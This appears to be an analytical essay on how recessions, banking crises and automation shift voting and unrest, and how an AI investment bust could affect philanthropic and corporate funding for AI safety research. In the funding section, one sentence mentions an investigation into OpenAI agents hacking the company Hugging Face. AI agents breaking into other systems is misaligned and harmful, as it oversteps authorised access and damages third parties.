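*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties did not gain significantly.

To separate the effect of a crisis from that of a recession, they followed each country for five years from the start of a downturn, controlling for growth and inflation. The table shows the changes after five years, using data since 1950.

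| Kind of recession | Far-right vote | Governing parties' vote | Street protests, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a banking crisis | +36% | −5% | +30% |
| Without a banking crisis | +9% | 0% | −2% |
| Very deep, without a banking crisis | +29% | 0% | +4% |

These are approximate percentage changes relative to the original figure, not percentage points, so a party with 6% of the vote that gains 36% ends up with about 8%.

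Ordinary recessions seem to do little political damage, but it is less clear that banking crises do more than other equally deep slumps. Few very deep recessions happened without a banking crisis, so the effect of those recessions on the far-right vote could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of almost 80%. Between the world wars, ordinary recessions also raised the far-right vote, by about 22%, and the difference between their effect and that of banking crises was not statistically significant.

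A banking crisis would probably cause more anger, though. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a natural disaster, but blame politicians for a financial crash that they could have prevented. Governments also tend to rescue banks, which is very unpopular.

An event counts as a crisis in their data only if banks suffer runs or losses large enough to cause bankruptcies, forced mergers or government rescues. A fall in share prices alone is not enough, so the dot-com crash would not qualify, and neither would an AI bust that hurt only shareholders.

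The political effects of a crisis usually fade. The rise in the far-right vote was no longer statistically significant after the eighth year, and almost all the other measures had returned to their earlier levels after ten. But a government elected in the meantime can do permanent harm, as Germany's did after 1933. Since 1950, parliaments have gained about one party on average after a crisis, which can make it harder to agree on a response while the economy is still weak.

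### Sharp rises in unemployment

Slumps affect voters partly through unemployment. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) compared voting across 226 European regions before and after the 2008 crisis, and estimated that each additional percentage point of unemployment added 2 to 4 points to the vote for anti-establishment parties. Trust in national parliaments and the European Parliament also fell, especially among people without a degree, while trust in other people hardly changed.

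The change in unemployment predicted these votes but its level did not, which is the most direct evidence that volatility matters for politics. Voters may therefore react more strongly to a jump in unemployment from 3% to 8% than to a steady rate of 9%.

Simply comparing unemployment and votes across regions could mislead, because a region in long-term decline might have both rising unemployment and angry voters. Algan and colleagues therefore predicted each region's rise in unemployment from how much it had relied on construction before the crisis, and checked whether the predicted rise went with a change in votes. They used construction because the regions that had built the most lost many jobs when the housing boom ended, mainly because of the boom and not local politics.

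This method works only if construction affected votes through unemployment alone. If building booms also attracted immigrants and voters reacted to that, for example, the estimate would be wrong. Algan and colleagues found no sign that immigration or education explained the result, but they acknowledged that the method was not as good as a randomized experiment.

If rising unemployment drives people to populist parties, falling unemployment might win them back, but a recovery does not guarantee it. Giavazzi (2017), commenting on the paper, called its findings good news for a recovering Europe. Unemployment in the European Union fell from about 8% in 2017 to about 6% in 2024, yet the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, increased its share of the vote from about 13% in 2017 to 21% in 2025. Immigration and high inflation probably contributed to the party's gains.

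### Permanent loss of work

Automation can change how people vote even when the economy is steady. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied industrial robots in 14 Western European countries from 1993 to 2016. When a region's exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, radical-right parties, whose average vote share was only 5.7%, won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote.

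Local politics might influence how many robots firms buy, so Anelli and colleagues estimated each region's exposure from how quickly foreign firms in its industries adopted robots. For example, a region that had specialised in making cars before robots spread counted as highly exposed if foreign car makers later bought many robots.

Most of the extra votes probably came from people who had not lost a job to a robot. One standard deviation is roughly 20 additional robots per 100,000 workers over two years. The paper cites an American estimate that each robot eliminates six jobs, which would mean that only about 0.1% of workers lose their jobs. But many others may earn less or fear losing their jobs too. In surveys, people whose background made them more vulnerable to automation were more worried about unemployment, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence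 politics.

Left-wing parties did not benefit, although other research finds that workers at risk of automation want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer trust governments to compensate them, and that weaker unions have loosened workers' ties to the left. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), they found that the shift to the right remained after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, and globalisation.

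### The threshing machine riots

Permanent job losses can be most dangerous when a short shock comes on top of them. In early nineteenth-century England, farm workers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain by hand to loosen it from the husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From 1830 to 1832, rural workers burned property and smashed machines in more than 3,000 riots.

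*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) covers 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6% of the others.

The study used differences in soil to test whether the machines caused the riots. Wheat was the only crop that farmers could profitably thresh by machine, and they grew less of it on heavy clay. After controlling for other differences, parishes with only heavy clay had 0.033 fewer machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine caused about 6.5 riots (0.214/0.033).

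That number is far too high to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the data contain only about one machine in nine, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still a large effect.

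The machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but the parishes best suited to them did not become more violent than others until 1830. That year, the harvest was poor and news arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. The American Economic Association quotes Voth comparing the riots to a wildfire, in which someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry". A recession after several years of AI layoffs could similarly trigger unrest, even if the layoffs alone had caused little.

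Other work nearby made riots less likely. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Having many possible employers in a large city will not help displaced office workers much if those employers are all automating the same work.

### Shocks that led to democracy or social insurance

Political instability can improve a country's institutions. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that a temporary 1% fall in income in sub-Saharan Africa raised the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy by 1.3 percentage points. The chance was normally 3.6% a year, so a 5% fall in income would raise it to about 10%.

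They explain this with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. People have less to lose from protesting when their incomes are low. An autocrat could promise them money, but they know he could break the promise once the economy recovers, so he has to give them lasting political power instead.

Brückner and Ciccone used rainfall to identify the effect because a drought reduces farm income and governments can't cause one. Rain could also affect protests directly, for instance by flooding roads. But in countries with small farming sectors, low rainfall had no significant effect on either income or democracy. This suggests that rain affects democracy mainly through income, but it also means we can learn little from the study about rich countries. In an earlier version of the paper, Brückner and Ciccone found that rainfall did not affect moves from democracy to autocracy,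 which is mildly reassuring.

The English riots also helped bring about reform. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote to more men, although two years later it made poor relief much harsher. During the Great Depression, the United States created federal old-age pensions and a national system of unemployment insurance, and no far-right party came close to power.

Germany cut public spending and unemployment benefits instead. The economic historian Gregori Galofré-Vilà and his colleagues found that the Nazi vote was 2 to 5 percentage points higher where austerity was one standard deviation more severe. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found a similar pattern in Britain after 2010, where support for the anti-EU party UKIP grew more in districts that lost the most from welfare cuts.

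A generous welfare state does not always prevent a backlash, however. Funke and colleagues report that the True Finns, a populist party, rose from 4.1% of the vote in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011, although Finland has some of the strongest social insurance in the world. There is therefore stronger evidence that cutting benefits in a slump is dangerous than that high benefits keep politics calm.

### How AI could differ from robots

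Robots mostly replaced factory workers, and the people they hurt were less educated on average. According to Brookings, AI can do more of the work of well-paid graduates, who often live in big cities. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Tang, 2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed, and construction labourers and nursing aides among the least. Graduates are more likely to vote and usually have more savings, so they could react quite differently from the people robots hurt.

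Studies of AI exposure and voting disagree on the direction of the effect. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that Western Europeans in exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found more support for the radical right among exposed workers in 26 European countries, but its surveys predate ChatGPT, so most of those workers had never used the kind of AI that now threatens their jobs.

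The two results may also differ because AI helps some exposed workers and threatens others. If many of those it now helps later lose their jobs, their politics could change. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) argues that graduates who feel threatened by technology may turn to right-wing populists, as less educated workers have done.

The response may also depend on what people want from their work. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of about 5,700 people in four countries, found that older British workers who valued community and feared that AI would replace them were more supportive of redistribution. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democratic voters in the United States to be more exposed than Republicans because Democrats tend to be younger and more urban. AI layoffs could therefore strengthen the left in one country and the populist right in another.

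Worry about AI can affect attitudes before anyone loses a job. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that, in experiments in the United States and Britain, people told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. Most people already believe AI displaces more work than it creates, according to the research news service AlphaGalileo. That belief isn't evidence of how many jobs AI has displaced, and a drop in trust measured just after people read a message may not last until the next election. But the experiments suggest that frequent news of layoffs could reduce trust even while unemployment is low.

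### Why rare, deep slumps are the larger risk

A rare, deep slump with bank failures is a larger political risk than frequent mild recessions. Algan and colleagues estimated that anti-establishment parties gain 2 to 4 percentage points of the vote for each point that unemployment rises. Furman attributed a fall of 0.3 points in US unemployment to the AI boom. If a bust reversed that fall and the estimate applied, these parties would gain only 0.6 to 1.2 points. If unemployment rose by 5 points, as it did after 2007, they would gain 10 to 20.

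These figures are rough because the estimate comes from comparing European regions and the United States has only two large parties. American voters would be more likely to express their anger by choosing outsiders in party primaries. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, while a 10-point shift could change what both parties stand for.

If automation smooths small shocks and worsens large ones, politics could become less stable even if recessions become rarer. The danger would be greatest if a banking crisis came after years of job losses, when many households had already used up their savings.

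The timing also affects what governments can afford. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the robot study, told Bocconi University that he was fairly optimistic about automation because the firms that adopt robots are successful and produce money that governments could redistribute. A bust would remove much of that money, so it would be safer to strengthen unemployment insurance during the boom than to wait for a crisis, when the government would be weaker.

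## What greater volatility would mean for spending on AI safety

A bust would threaten spending on AI safety because much of the money comes from AI companies and from people who made their fortunes in technology shares. This spending includes the staff and computing power used to make AI systems safe and oversee them. A bust might also slow AI development, so lower spending on safety would not necessarily mean more danger.

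### Who pays for safety work

AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't publish their safety budgets, which depend on revenue, investors' patience and how much managers value the work. Philanthropic spending is easier to estimate. The 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. These figures are rough because some funders give to one another and others have published nothing for 2025. The 2026 total is about 0.25% of the hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure. The table shows the six largest funders.

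| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, some of which it invests in companies |
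| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |

These funders are less independent than they look. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, will provide about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Macroscopic (under an earlier name) and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation also funds safety research, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. It isn't clear how much of those stakes they still hold.

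Government spending on AI safety depends on tax revenue and political priorities, and no reliable total exists. Some public programmes also rely on AI companies. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Independent evaluators and research groups depend on these funders for money and often on AI companies for access to models. Redwood Research is an example. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Coefficient's staff recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

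### What a boom and a bust do to safety budgets

A boom raises the cost of safety work as well as the funding available for it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) encourages the organization's grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, so that they can compete for staff.

Suppose funders spend $100 million on researchers who cost $500,000 each, which pays for 200 people. In a boom, funders double their spending, but the cost of a researcher rises to $800,000, so the money pays for only 250. If a bust then cuts spending to $140 million while salaries stay high, only 175 researchers keep their jobs. If the cost later falls back to $500,000, the same $140 million pays for 280, more than at the height of the boom. A bust would probably do the most damage in its first year or two, before salaries and the price of computing power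 fell.

Booms can also hurt safety teams inside companies, because managers rush to release products before their rivals do. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. One of them said the company had put new products ahead of safety.

In a bust, safety spending can fall even as its share of AI spending rises. If a company spends $100 billion on AI, including $1 billion (1%) on safety, and then halves its AI spending but cuts safety spending by only 30%, to $700 million, safety's share rises to 1.4%. The share matters more for work that grows with AI development, such as testing each new model, while the total matters more for research into methods that would work on any model.

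A delay in AI development could make up for lower total spending on safety. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is five years away and companies spend $1 billion a year on safety. They will have spent $5 billion by the time it arrives. If a bust cuts spending to $700 million a year, reaching $5 billion takes just over seven years. The bust would therefore have to delay dangerous AI by more than two years to leave people equally well prepared, assuming each dollar buys the same amount of research.

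### Do firms cut research in recessions?

Evidence on how research and development (R&D) in general responds to recessions is only indirect evidence about safety. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, found that American firms' R&D usually weakened in recessions between 1954 and 2002, even though moving people from production to research should cost a firm less when sales are weak. The pattern was even clearer among firms with plenty of cash or high net worth, so a lack of credit can't be the whole explanation.

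In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, Barlevy (2007) argued that firms are short-sighted about research because rivals soon build on their ideas. Suppose a new idea normally earns $10 million a year but only $6 million during a one-year recession. If rivals catch up after two years, launching the idea at the start of the recession reduces its total earnings by 20%, from $20 million to $16 million. If the firm could keep the idea to itself for ten years, the loss would be only 4%.

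Other research supports this explanation. Sedgley, Burger and Tan cite a 2014 study which found that R&D follows the business cycle more closely in industries where products become obsolete faster and patents give less protection. AI products become obsolete quickly, so AI research budgets could fall sharply in a bust.

Evidence from France suggests that credit matters more. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) covers 13,000 firms between 1994 and 2004. In downturns, R&D rose at firms that could borrow freely and fell at firms that couldn't. The difference appeared only in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to offer as security.

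Both explanations suggest that AI companies short of money would cut research. The French result implies that cash-rich companies such as Google could maintain or even increase their research, while Barlevy's implies that they would cut it too.

Spending on safety research may not rise and fall with the economy as other R&D spending does. Much of this research brings in little direct profit even in a boom, so Barlevy's reason for waiting until sales are strong applies less. Companies do safety work partly to satisfy regulators, customers and their own staff. If those pressures lasted through a bust, companies would have a reason to keep funding the work, but otherwise it would be easy to cut.

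### What happened in 2022 and 2023

The closest precedent for a sudden loss of safety funding is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had become a major funder of AI safety within months of its launch. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Some organisations also had to return money they had received, including the charity Effective Ventures, which agreed to repay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

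Other funders could not easily replace the money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that its available assets fell by half over this period and then recovered half of the loss. It paused most new commitments in the areas the Future Fund had supported. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply, but warned that it expected to become more selective.

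However, the setback to Open Philanthropy's giving was temporary. Its annual grants across all causes nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. An established funder can keep giving through a crash if it has enough wealth left and is willing to spend it. FTX was also unusual because it failed through fraud.

Technology companies cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, including some in teams that worked on responsible AI. Twitter dismissed nearly all of a team that studied the harms of its algorithms. Microsoft eliminated an AI ethics team in early 2023, around the time it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. These teams worked mostly on problems such as bias, and Microsoft kept other staff who worked on responsible AI. But a company can cut this kind of work while spending much more on AI, as Microsoft did.

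### How exposed are funders now?

The OpenAI Foundation seems the most exposed of the large funders, because its wealth depends on the value of one AI company. As of November 2026, it had not published a list of its AI safety grants, so it is hard to tell how much of the expected $250 million it has committed.

Greater volatility would affect Coefficient mainly through its largest donors' wealth. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they would by default donate all their shares to a malaria charity. This reduces the conflict of interest when Coefficient funds work on AI policy, but doesn't protect its donors from a fall in other technology shares.

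A moderate fall in those shares might not reduce Coefficient's grants much, because staff time is the main limit on its work in 2026 and it may already have more money than its staff can spend well. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A loss as large as the one in 2022 would be harder to absorb, especially if other donors cut back at the same time.

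### Would a crash make AI safer?

Some people concerned about AI risk would welcome a crash. AI companies would have less money for chips and data centres, and investors might put less pressure on them to release new models. That would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up.

A crash could also make regulation easier to pass. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests using a lull in company lobbying to establish lasting rules. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should prepare reforms in advance, because lawmakers in a crisis tend to drop anything that takes time to design. He proposes separating AI developers from data-centre owners, creating a new regulator for AI and digital markets, and turning abandoned data centres into a public computing service. Such a service could give safety researchers cheap computing power just as private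 funding fell.

History gives this argument some support. Congress passed strict accounting rules within weeks of WorldCom's fraud coming to light in 2002, and a major banking law two years after the 2008 crisis. But both laws dealt mainly with the causes of the crises that prompted them. After an AI crash, Congress might well regulate data-centre debt and ignore dangerous models. None of Ramzanali's eight main proposals focuses on such models, although the new regulator he proposes could cover them.

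A crash might also do little to slow the most advanced developers. Leicht argued in *Bubble Politics* (2025) that a bust would hurt them less than many other AI businesses, and that most of the funding for the next few years of computing power was already committed. Google and Microsoft could keep investing out of their other profits. If he is right, the delay could easily be shorter than the two years needed in the example above, while safety groups outside the companies would still lose money.

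A shakeout that left fewer companies could ease competition between them or intensify it. In the textbook contest used earlier to explain over-investment, five equal firms each spend 16% of the value of the prize, for a total of 80%. If only two survive, each spends 25%, and the total falls to 50%. There would be fewer developers to watch, but each would be under more pressure to win.

Leicht also worries that safety advocates would lose credibility in a crash. Many have gained influence by predicting rapid progress, so politicians might take a crash as proof that the advocates had exaggerated. This danger has probably shrunk since he wrote, because there is now much more evidence of what AI can do. But share prices are easier to follow than technical progress, and a crash would give an excuse to politicians who already opposed regulation.

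Government rescues could weaken oversight too. Ramzanali opposes bailouts, but says any company receiving help should give the public something in return, such as shares. Shares would let taxpayers benefit from a recovery, but would also give the government a financial reason to regulate those companies less strictly. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that struggling AI companies could turn to military contracts, and that China's AI industry would be better protected from a crash. Fear of falling behind China could then lead the US government to speed up AI development.

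A crash alone would not reliably make AI safer. It would help most if it delayed the leading companies by several years and governments had rules ready to pass. It would do the most harm if those companies continued almost as before while philanthropic funding collapsed.

### How to keep safety budgets steady

Multi-year grants let organisations plan ahead and keep their staff through a short bust. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to safety over three to seven years. But a funder that loses its assets may be unable to keep its promises, as FTX's grantees learned. Funders could protect a multi-year grant by paying it in advance or setting the money aside in safe bonds.

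Reserves can protect an organisation if its funders withdraw. A group that spends $10 million a year and loses half its income for two years needs $10 million in reserve to avoid cuts. But money held in reserve can't fund work now, which is a bigger drawback if dangerous AI could arrive soon. Coefficient argues that money today is worth more than the same money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow. A reserve is easier to justify for paying staff who would be hard to replace than for buying computing power, which would probably become cheaper in a bust.

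Having several funders also helps, but only if they don't all own the same shares. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a safety research group with several funders. If most of them were rich because of AI, however, they could all cut their grants in the same year.

Governments could require companies to fund safety according to a formula. The simplest, a fixed share of each year's AI spending, would cut safety budgets in every bust. Suppose AI spending rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion over five years, then drops to $50 billion and stays there. A rule of 1% of current spending would provide $1 billion at the peak and $500 million a year later. A rule of 1% of average spending over the past five years would provide $600 million at the peak, $660 million the next year and $680 million the year after that. The five-year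 rule would keep safety spending steady through the bust, but provide less at the height of the boom, when companies may be releasing models fastest. A company close to bankruptcy might not be able to pay, so it would be safer to collect the money during the boom and hold it in a separate fund.

Barlevy suggested that governments could subsidise research during recessions, but warned that firms might take the money without doing much extra work. Grants to universities and independent safety groups would reduce that problem, because these groups have less reason to treat the money as profit. Governments would have to plan the grants in advance, since most recessions end before a new programme can start.

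Some funders have a reason to keep their AI shares despite the risk. If AI progresses faster than expected, the shares should rise in value, giving the funders more money just when safety work is most urgent. The strategy fails if share prices crash while AI keeps improving, as could happen if interest rates rose or competition wiped out profits. A funder could guard against that by keeping enough money in bonds to cover several years of planned grants and only the rest in AI shares.
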